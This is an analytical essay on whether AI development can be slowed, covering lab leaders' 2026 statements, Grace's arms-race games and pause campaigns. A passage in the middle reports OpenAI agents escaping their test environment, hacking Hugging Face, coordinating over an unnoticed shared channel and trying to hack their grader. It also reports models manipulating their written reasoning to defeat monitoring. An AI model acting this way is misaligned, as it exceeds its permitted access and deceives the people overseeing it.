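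Amodei's own proposal weakens this premise further. He wanted democracies to deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment, which he thought could delay the autocracies by a few years. Democracies could then spend some of that time building AI more carefully, which he called a "slight moderation" in the pace of development. But if an autocracy is one year behind and chip controls delay it by three more, democracies could slow down by three years and keep their original lead. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, so a three-year delay could more than double the time left to prepare. He could reply that using the whole margin would be reckless, because intelligence about a rival is unreliable and chips can be smuggled. Those risks are a reason to choose a shorter delay, but they don't show that a substantial one is untenable.

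Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei called the belief that AI will inevitably destroy humanity "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that nobody can slow AI could also be self-fulfilling, if laboratories and governments accept it and do not try.

He has since shifted his position, calling in September for slower development, coordinated across the American industry and internationally. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he still described stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

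### Whether the new laboratories made the race faster or safer

Founding a careful laboratory can reduce the danger even if it makes the race worse, so the two effects need to be compared. Suppose that whoever builds powerful AI first determines the outcome. Let *r* be the chance of disaster if an existing laboratory wins without a new competitor, and *a* the chance of disaster if the new laboratory wins. Let *w* be the new laboratory's chance of winning, and *d* the amount by which its presence raises the danger from the others. Founding it reduces the overall risk if

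*w* × (*r* − *a*) > (1 − *w*) × *d*

In another invented example, the new laboratory has a one in three chance of winning and would lower the risk from 20% to 10% if it won. Founding it then helps as long as it raises the others' risk by less than five percentage points. If its example makes the others safer, *d* is negative and the case for founding it is much stronger. Nobody has measured these quantities, but there is some evidence about *d*.

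Much of the evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic sped up the race. According to Anthropic, several of its founders worked out the scaling laws at OpenAI in 2019. These laws showed that developers could reliably improve AI by making it larger. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. So Amodei's own team helped discover the simple recipe that he later gave as a reason nobody could stop AI. Others would probably have found it, since researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published related results in 2017. But OpenAI demonstrated it on a scale that competitors could not ignore.

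Google had built a capable chatbot by 2021 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic trained Claude in spring 2022 and also held it back. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Google hurried to bring out a rival, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic's restraint therefore achieved little by itself, as unilateral futility predicts. But OpenAI, which Altman had proposed so that somebody better than Google would build AI first, released its chatbot before Google did.

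Amodei accepts part of the charge. In November he wrote that a company can influence its rivals more if it is in the lead, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the influence justifies the acceleration, and describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice that attracts good employees, and other companies copy it to avoid losing them. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it after a few recruits do so.

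He sees directly how companies recruit, but he also has an obvious interest in the conclusion, and he named no practice that spread this way. The best public example is probably Anthropic's scaling policy. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, although the British government had also been pressing companies to publish safety policies. Anthropic justified rewriting its own policy in 2026 by saying that others might go ahead without strong safeguards. So its example had spread the idea of a written policy but had not created enough confidence that competitors would pause. Competition for staff may be enough to spread practices that demand little of a company, but a long pause could make a company lose its position.

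OpenAI's different defence is that competition prevents any one company from gaining too much power. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman made this argument in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, where they also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Judged against Altman's fear in 2015, founding OpenAI succeeded, because Google does not control AI alone. But in the race model, adding evenly matched teams usually makes a disaster more likely, so using competition to prevent concentrated power can increase the risk of an accident.

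Some insiders reject these defences. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that many researchers at the two companies believed AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%.

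On 18 November the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the centre had joined a public protest before Anthropic sold shares on the stock market. The protest statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, accuses the company of warning about AI that improves itself while it "races to build it first", and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The word "quietly" is unfair to the February revision, which Anthropic announced publicly and explained. The signatories also want very different things. Nate Soares is president of MIRI, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon is known for urging faster development. Their agreement shows how widely people distrust Anthropic's claim to be the safe company, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic made the race more dangerous.

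Amodei answers that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. A recent example came on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it was delaying its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and might wait longer if Amodei was not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Six weeks is too short to show that a company can sustain a long pause, and a company that delays a release can still use the model or train the next one. But the delay does show that a leading laboratory can slow down a little by itself without an immediate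 penalty, which leaves Anthropic with less excuse for promising nothing in a close race.

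## The campaign to slow AI and the laboratories' own call in 2026

Few people around the Singularity Institute campaigned to slow AI down before 2022. In December of that year, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) that this was a mistake. She wrote that people had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI despite the difficulty. She saw a double standard when that went badly, somebody suggested stopping the dangerous AI instead, and the same people replied that coordinating so many others was hopelessly ambitious.

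Grace tentatively guessed that some attempts to slow AI were worthwhile, though she did not claim to know that slowing it would work. She wanted people to think about such attempts as hard as they had thought about technical safety. Even if both tasks were enormous, slowing AI might be harder because people could lobby against it. But her opponents had seldom compared the two before deciding which to attempt.

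### Slowing AI without a treaty

Grace suspected "slowing down AI" made people picture either terrorism or a utopian world agreement. She used it for anything that slowed AI progress overall, moved effort from dangerous work to safer work, or halted one kind of work until researchers were confident it was safe. Researchers could decline to advance the field, and funders could stop funding work that did. Laboratories could publish less of what helped their rivals, or agree in advance when they would pause. Governments could restrict the production and sale of chips. Journals could verify a result and record who found it first without printing the details.

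She also pointed out that people often coordinate without any agreement. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody wants to. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even if they think those clothes look better, because it would seem odd. If AI is likely to kill the people who build it, spreading good information might achieve much of what a treaty would, and countries with similar interests might pass similar laws without consulting one another.

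The comparison with eating sand is too hopeful. Sand is unpleasant from the first mouthful, whereas a laboratory that builds a more capable model usually makes money from it, and any catastrophe would come later and harm everyone. The comparison with clothes is better, because stigma can restrain people who would gain by breaking a rule. But stigma depends on disapproval from the people around you, and many of the people around AI researchers admire their work.

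### The arms race

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had set out the case against slowing down a few months earlier. As Grace summarises it, his main argument was that safety campaigners would mostly slow the more careful American companies, because those were the ones that listened to them. Reckless companies and foreign governments would carry on, and the future would then depend on their competence and values. He thought worldwide coordination would be extremely difficult, since some countries are large, frightening and hard to talk to.

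Suppose a careful laboratory is twelve months ahead of a careless one and plans to use that lead for safety work at the end. If campaigners delay the careful laboratory by nine months but don't slow the careless one, only three months remain for that work. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, made a similar objection to Grace's essay. He argued that if the public demanded limits on computing power for companies that say they are building AGI, the limits might apply to companies with safety teams but not to those that dismissed the danger and claimed to be building only tools.

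This is a serious objection to boycotts, public criticism and voluntary promises, all of which work best on people with a conscience. It is weaker against a law that applies to every company using more than a certain amount of computing power, whatever the company calls its product. Such a law would still not cover foreign developers.

Grace answered the foreign part of the objection with some simple games. Two sides each choose whether to build, and building costs one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. In her second game, any building destroys everything, which costs both sides ten units. In the third, building destroys everything half the time, and otherwise the arms race continues as before. These are the results for one side:

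| Your choice | The other side's choice | Arms race | Certain destruction | 50% risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Build | Abstain | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Abstain | Build | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Abstain | Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the arms race, each side does better to build, whatever the other does. If building is certain to end in destruction, abstaining is always better. If the risk is 50%, each side does best to copy the other, so mutual restraint is stable once both sides expect it.

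The same figures show how much risk restraint requires. Let *p* be the chance that building destroys everything. Building while the other side abstains is worth

−1 − 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 9 − 20*p*

which is better than the 0 from abstaining only if *p* is below 45%. If the other side builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and abstaining is worth −10, so building is better unless *p* is above 90%.

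The 45% threshold depends on payoffs that Grace invented, and extinction is surely worse than losing ten times the cost of a weapon. The choice of payoffs matters because she reports that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at only 5–10%. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the lower threshold falls to 9/110, or about 8%, while the upper one stays at 90%. A government that believed the risk was 10% should then abstain if it trusts its rival to abstain, and build if it does not. Mutual inspections could then be enough to stop the race. But the game gives a government no reason to stop alone while its rival builds, unless it believes the risk is above 90%.

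Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one case, a player did best by putting all its effort into safety, even though the rival put in none and an unaligned AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom. This was because the rival benefited from half of the player's safety work. A hostile rival might use much less than half, which could change the best strategy. Her more modest conclusion, that the existence of a rival isn't enough to determine whether to race, holds up well.

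### Whether a short delay is worth having

Yudkowsky had argued earlier in 2022 that restraint by the leading developers would only delay the danger "unless computer hardware and computer software progress are both brought to complete severe halts" everywhere. Grace quotes his prediction that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He thought that within two years of the first developer being able to build an AI that could do this, five others would be able to as well.

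Grace accepted that people would probably not avoid AGI forever and that huge efforts might delay it by only a couple of years, but she thought those years could be very valuable. One year gives humanity eight billion person-years, and only a tiny part of that time has to be spent on something useful. Relations between countries change, and so does public opinion, which shifted within weeks in February 2020, so a year's delay might win people over and lead to further delay. She added that regulation and public distaste often hold a technology back for much longer than a year or two.

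Shah's other objection was that a delay could make the eventual arrival more dangerous. If chips and algorithms keep improving while laboratories are barred from training larger models, an "overhang" of unused capability builds up. If a rule froze the largest training runs for two years while better chips and methods tripled what a laboratory could do each year, laboratories could jump ninefold when the rule ended, with no intermediate models to learn from. A misaligned AI would also have more computing power available to it.

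The overhang is a good reason not to end a pause abruptly. Governments could raise the limit in stages, or restrict chips as well as training, and companies that could not train larger models might buy fewer chips anyway. A six-month pause that a government then lifted all at once would be the worst kind in this respect.

### Friends in the laboratories

Alexander also argued that campaigners might lose the friendship between the AI laboratories and their safety critics, and then lose the campaign as well. He compared the situation roughly to oil companies and environmentalists belonging to a single "fossil fuel community". People from the laboratories and their critics went to the same parties, and many people who worried about AI worked at the companies building it. That friendship helped to get safety taken seriously inside the laboratories. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher whom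 Grace quotes, expected regulation to fail because everyone likes research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected AI researchers to come to see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites.

Grace replied that asking AI researchers to be careful does not betray them, because they do not want to destroy the world either and have no moral right to endanger it. She added that if the safety community could not risk offending its friends, somebody outside it could run the campaign. She was right that the campaign would not be a betrayal, but Alexander was also predicting how the laboratories would react, and she conceded that they might punish their critics.

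She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories that the danger deserved priority would produce "a decent slow-down", but warned that she had little evidence for this.

### From a six-month pause to a treaty, 2023 to 2025

The first large public campaign began in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. In an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

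No leading laboratory announced a pause. In April, Altman said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 and that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk, who had signed the letter, founded a new AI company, xAI, the same year. In May, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In November, the United States, China and other governments attended a summit on AI safety in Britain.

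These events count against Grace's guess about the ten leaders. By mid-2023, three of the most important had publicly ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war, yet their companies kept developing AI at full speed. Believing in the danger was evidently not enough to make them stop, since each could also believe that stopping alone would be useless and that a joint stop was impossible.

Yudkowsky thought the March letter asked for too little and did not sign it. In Time magazine he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and be prepared to bomb a data centre whose operators broke the rules. They would also lower the permitted amount of computing power over time, as better algorithms made it possible to build dangerous systems with less.

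That last measure addresses his 2008 objection that restricting supercomputers would eventually fail because ordinary machines would catch up. But as the limit fell, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller machines. He was now advocating a unanimous strategy of the kind he had called unworkable, though he still thought governments were very unlikely to adopt it. He had changed his position mainly because he no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time.

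Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same case to the public in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggested making it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. In October the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in a statement. The ban would last until certain conditions were met, unlike the six-month pause proposed in 2023. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the Trump ally Steve Bannon, but not the heads of the leading laboratories.

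Researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty that November. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used in training, track AI chips and check how they were used. It would also forbid research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. The drafters thought this would work if states adopted it immediately, but admitted that the political will did not exist. They rejected the form of coordination pessimism which holds that no agreement could work, but accepted for the time being that nobody would make one.

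### The laboratories begin to ask for brakes

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that its models were becoming able to design their successors. This would be recursive self-improvement, in which each advance in AI helps produce the next. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the company's code. Semafor reported that Anthropic had called for a slowdown, but it quoted a co-founder as writing only that it would be good to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" development.

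Anthropic did not offer to pause by itself. It argued that a pause by one laboratory would change who was in the lead without giving society the deliberation it needed, according to Quartz (2026). It said a meaningful pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop together, a passage the Council on Foreign Relations quotes while arguing that the race can't slow down. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that both the United States and China would have to take part. Amodei was also impatient with governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

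Some researchers outside the laboratories wanted to go much further. On 9 July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". One of the planners, Thomas Larsen, wanted to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

Later in July, laboratory employees published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,386 signatories by mid-September. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included senior figures such as Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao.

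Some signatories discussed coordination in personal comments beneath the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and that nobody was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, and wanted the laboratories to start designing mechanisms for it before the government did. The players lack this common knowledge in Grace's middle game, where each side does best to copy the other. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

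The statement is also evidence against the fear that talk of slowing down would turn AI researchers into enemies, since more than a thousand of them asked for the tools to slow AI down. But they were willing partly because their own work had begun to alarm them, so they might not have been as receptive to a campaign in 2022.

### An incident at OpenAI and Pachocki's essay

That summer, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier-model development. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* recounts that investigators then learned OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that nobody had noticed until the break-in. Amodei later wrote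 that the agents had behaved like a fanatically devoted collective, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them.

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". Alignment means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. OpenAI had relied heavily on reading its models' written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but he reported that this was becoming less reliable because models were getting better at manipulating their reasoning and more capable without writing any of it down.

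He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make such standards compulsory. He also wanted international coordination on AI to become a top priority. But he said OpenAI would keep directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier". He added that this did not make faster research the right choice collectively.

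OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. On the day of the essay, it also announced that its research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* presented the combination as odd. Fortune (2026) qualified that figure, reporting that when agents completed a task of four to eight hours, a person had usually had to step in at least once.

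Pachocki's position is consistent, because someone who believes that slowing down alone is futile can sincerely want everyone to slow down while refusing to go first. But the same belief gives his rivals the same excuse, and an essay does not change what any of them gains by continuing. His promise that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" was more useful, though he did not say what would make it necessary.

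He said the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that powerful AI may be needed to defend against other AI, for instance by fixing insecure software before attackers find the flaws. This argument does not depend on staying ahead. He also warned against letting it become an excuse for recklessness.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In January he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable. He now wrote that companies had to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6–12 months a swarm like the one at OpenAI, but more capable, could take over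 the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and work out how to verify that everyone complied.

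Amodei said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It meant allowing enough time to make each model safe and for outsiders to confirm that it was safe. Many reports reasonably summarized this as a call for a global slowdown, but it was not a call for a pause.

He also defended having ignored earlier calls for a pause. A pause in 2023 had "made little sense", he wrote, because the models were too weak to show what could go wrong, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two was worth much more now that models could deceive people and attack computers.

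This is a good argument about when to use a delay for experiments, but it leaves out other uses of the time. The signatories of the 2023 letter had wanted laboratories to use the six months to develop shared safety protocols audited by independent experts, which is close to Amodei's first two steps. In July 2026 he had signed a statement saying that the world still lacked the tools to pace AI. People could have started building those tools in 2023, even without dangerous models to study.

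The political scientist Dave Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but thought Amodei was the wrong person to control the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf wrote that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. He also rejected the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because supervisors can call on a government to punish the bank.

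Karpf is right about the penalties. Evaluators who can only watch and report will not make a company wait. They could still make a later agreement easier, because a rival that doubts a company's promise to slow down could ask the evaluators inside that company. Their value depends on whether the second and third steps ever follow.

### What the other leaders said

Hours before Amodei's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing the pace of development, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Altman and Musk then publicly backed Amodei (Murphy, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, 2026), but in doing so neither promised to stop any training.

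Musk's agreement in particular is weak evidence of what he will do, because he signed a stronger demand in 2023 and started a laboratory the same year. A public endorsement doesn't require a company to do anything until somebody specifies a limit and a date.

Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement between the major laboratories rare but saw other forces still pushing for acceleration. By 16 September, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) was reporting that the industry was split over whether companies should coordinate at all.

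### The replies from Washington and Beijing

President Donald Trump first responded by blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that China would not pause.

Bessent was applying coordination pessimism to a single country, and objecting to a proposal Amodei had not made. Even if China refused to pause, it might agree to slow down, or to accept inspections if American companies did the same. Bessent was also predicting China's response to an offer the United States had not made. Grace had noticed in 2022 that if only fear of China keeps America from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries do so.

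The Chinese government had already stated its general position. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it said that AI should always remain under human control and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. In July 2025 the government proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. These statements neither commit China to a slowdown nor rule one out.

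They do suggest where talks would run into trouble. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping American controls on exports of advanced chips, and he promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. Chinese leaders could see this as an invitation to stay in second place. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused him of agitating for an AI cold war and noted that he told CBS he had "a hawkish position on China". China might still accept unequal terms if its leaders feared losing control of AI more than falling behind. Otherwise they would probably want something in return, most obviously chips.

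During the Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocated industry-wide measures similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators, as Amodei noted with approval in November. Although a hotline doesn't restrain anyone, it requires each government to treat an accident in the other country as its own problem, as any later agreement would.

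### What had changed by December

By the end of November 2026, outside evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic. OpenAI had paused part of its development after the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic had announced its six-week delay to a new model and had gone ahead with its sale of shares. All of the slowing so far was voluntary and short, and each company had chosen its own timing.

By then Amodei was proposing that Congress require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. He also wanted a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier more generally. The speed limit is the most important of the five proposals because it would restrain the process that Amodei says changed his mind. The first three would mostly let governments and the public see what companies were doing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On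 Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### Which claims the leaders gave up

The laboratory leaders still believe AI will eventually arrive. Pachocki calls recursive self-improvement a natural conclusion of sustained technological progress, and Amodei still says stopping is infeasible, but both beliefs have always been compatible with a slowdown.

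The laboratories also still mostly believe that slowing down alone is futile. Anthropic and OpenAI will do some things alone, such as giving evaluators access or holding back a model for a few weeks, but neither offers to give up its place at the frontier. The July signatories said governments had to act because of competitive pressure.

Amodei became less pessimistic about coordination during 2026. In January he saw no way to enforce an agreement to slow down, or to persuade authoritarian states to join one. By September he thought companies in democracies could agree to slow down if governments helped, and that coordination with China was worth attempting. He remained pessimistic about a complete stop.

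The two reasons he gave for changing his mind, faster progress and a rogue swarm, make AI more dangerous but do not address the obstacles to coordination, such as the lack of inspectors and of trust in China. They could still make agreement more likely in the way Grace's games suggest, because a higher risk of disaster can turn a race that each side wants to win into one that each side would leave if the other did. That effect depends on governments and rivals seeing the danger too, and American officials had so far mostly disputed the danger or distrusted China.

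How much cooperation is needed depends on how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and companies in democracies might gain that time by giving up part of their lead. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the work will take many years. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown without China would end before the problem was solved.

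Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. A pause would use up part of the American lead, and China might take advantage of it. But it would also test Bessent's prediction, and if the prediction was right, the United States could resume with a somewhat smaller lead.

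## Did the belief shape strategy or justify it?

Someone who says nobody can stop AI may be giving the real reason for their plans, or may want to build AI anyway and find the belief convenient. Nobody can observe what they would have done if they had thought AI could be stopped, so the next best evidence is whether people's plans and beliefs changed together.

| Episode | What people thought unstoppable | What they did | What they neglected | What changed when the belief changed |
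|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularitarians, 1999–2001 | Nanotechnology by about 2010, and AI eventually | Planned to build AI first | Slowing nanotechnology, and AI safety | The belief stayed. The plan changed when Yudkowsky decided AI was dangerous too |
| Joy's critics, 2000 | Nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics | Proposed defences and voluntary guidelines | How a ban might work | The belief stayed. Joy himself moved towards defences |
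| Singularity Institute and Bostrom, 2001–2014 | AI, because any careless team might build it | Studied how to make AI safe | Regulation and public campaigns | The institute turned to policy in 2023, with little new hope that governments would act |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2015–2026 | Powerful AI, because a rival or an authoritarian state would build it | Founded laboratories at the frontier | Joint limits with rivals | Amodei called for slower development but kept building |
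| Campaign for a slowdown, 2022–2026 | AI in the long run, but not its pace | Wrote open letters and a draft treaty | Tools for checking compliance, which laboratory staff were still requesting in 2026 | Some campaigners gave up coordination pessimism, and others campaigned in spite of it |

In the earlier episodes, plans changed a great deal while the belief hardly changed. Yudkowsky went from hurrying AI to designing it carefully without ever deciding that governments could stop it. Because his belief stayed the same, it can't explain why his plan changed, but it may explain why no version of the plan involved the law.

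### Three comparisons

Bill Joy and Yudkowsky both feared machines that copy themselves. In 2000 Joy wanted people to give up research on them, while Yudkowsky wanted to build AI before they arrived. They disagreed about whether restraint could work, as one would expect if the belief shaped strategy. But they also disagreed about AI itself. Joy considered it one of the dangers, while Yudkowsky hoped it would save people from them. Their timelines differed too. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by about 2010, which left little time for a treaty, while Joy expected computers powerful enough to run an intelligent robot by 2030. Joy was also the chief scientist of a large company and had been given a magazine cover, while Yudkowsky was twenty and ran a mailing list. Neither had much direct evidence of danger, since nobody had built the machines they feared.

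If Yudkowsky had thought governments could hold back nanotechnology, he would have had less reason to hurry. He would probably still have wanted AI, since he had started his list to bring about the Singularity. The belief explains his approach to building AI better than his reasons for wanting it.

By 2023 Yudkowsky was calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs, though he still thought governments were very unlikely to impose one. His strategy had reversed while his pessimism about coordination had barely changed. In 2022, in a passage that Grace quotes, he had written that people could not simply decide not to build AGI "because GPUs are everywhere" (GPUs are the chips that run most AI). A year later the chips were no rarer, but instead of treating their spread as a reason not to try, he wanted governments to track every advanced chip sold.

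Other things had changed since 2000. AI was visibly more capable, the largest training runs needed big data centres, and Time magazine would print his views. He had also lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. This probably mattered most, because pessimism about coordination turns people away from restraint only if they think another option is more likely to work. Suppose, using invented figures, that he had once given a worldwide halt a 2% chance of saving humanity and a careful AI project a 10% chance. If he then lowered his estimate for the project to 1%, the halt would become the better option even though he thought it no more likely to succeed than before.

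In January 2026 Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable, and in September he asked for slower development. In between, he saw AI progress speed up and OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. Of the three cases, his is the closest to a controlled comparison, because it involves one person at one company within eight months.

*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's rival OpenAI had already said in August that it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Berkowitz also describes a sudden surge of public and congressional outrage. Six days before Amodei's essay, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) had already noted an industry consensus that research should slow down.

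Any of these developments could have made a slowdown look more feasible to Amodei, but both reasons he gave were about danger. If he had rejected a slowdown in January only because nobody could arrange one, greater danger alone would not have changed his answer. He had also written in January that stronger evidence of danger might eventually justify much more significant action. He probably thought then that a slowdown was both hard to achieve and not yet worth its downsides, and used "untenable" to cover both judgements.

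### Other reasons for not slowing down

Many of these people simply wanted AI. Grace lists some less respectable motives that she had heard in conversations about slowing AI down, or suspected were at work. One was that a delay would be fine for future generations, but people alive now could die just before AI cures ageing. Some people who loved technology found it painful to side with the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Others were fascinated by making minds out of mathematics and did not want to feel that they shouldn't take part.

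This explanation fits Max More, who would have opposed relinquishment even if it were enforceable. It also fits Amodei, who started out as a biologist and joined the AI field in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually be the best way to speed up medicine. In September he wrote that his father had died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", so he would still have a reason to oppose one if someone showed him it was feasible.

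People could also want AI sooner for safety reasons. Grace quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argued in 2015 that faster AI could easily reduce humanity's overall risk of the worst catastrophes, because AI might help with other dangers.

The desire for AI explains less of Bostrom's position, since he calculated in 2003 that even a small gain in safety would justify a long delay. The belief that AI cannot be stopped seems to have influenced the strategy of people like him more than that of people who wanted speed for its own sake.

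Libertarian politics explains much about the Extropians and Yudkowsky's plans to evade regulators, but much less about Anthropic, which has repeatedly asked for regulation. Lack of political power better explains the Singularity Institute's strategy, since a tiny charity could not have obtained a treaty in 2003 and might sensibly have chosen research. But Bill Hibbard had no power either, and he still proposed a law. The laboratories' leaders can't cite a lack of power to excuse their recent record, because governments have been consulting them since 2023.

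Reluctance to offend friends at the laboratories can't have been a factor in 2000, when no such laboratories existed. It probably mattered more after 2015, as people who worried about AI took jobs at the companies building it. Grace adds that people dislike conflict in general. Trying to slow somebody else's project feels hostile, so it can seem to need a better justification than starting one's own.

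Money is also only a partial explanation. It could hardly have motivated the Singularitarians, who had very little of it, but it is an obvious motive for companies with investors to satisfy.

Grace also agreed with lc, a writer on the forum LessWrong, that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on slowing AI. She thought the taboo needed explaining, and suspected that people associated slowing AI with uncooperative or antisocial behaviour. A year after posting *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, its author recalled in a comment that people had mostly thought slowing AI "impossible or undesirable". Some of their reasons had been good, but many looked "pretty dumb" in hindsight.

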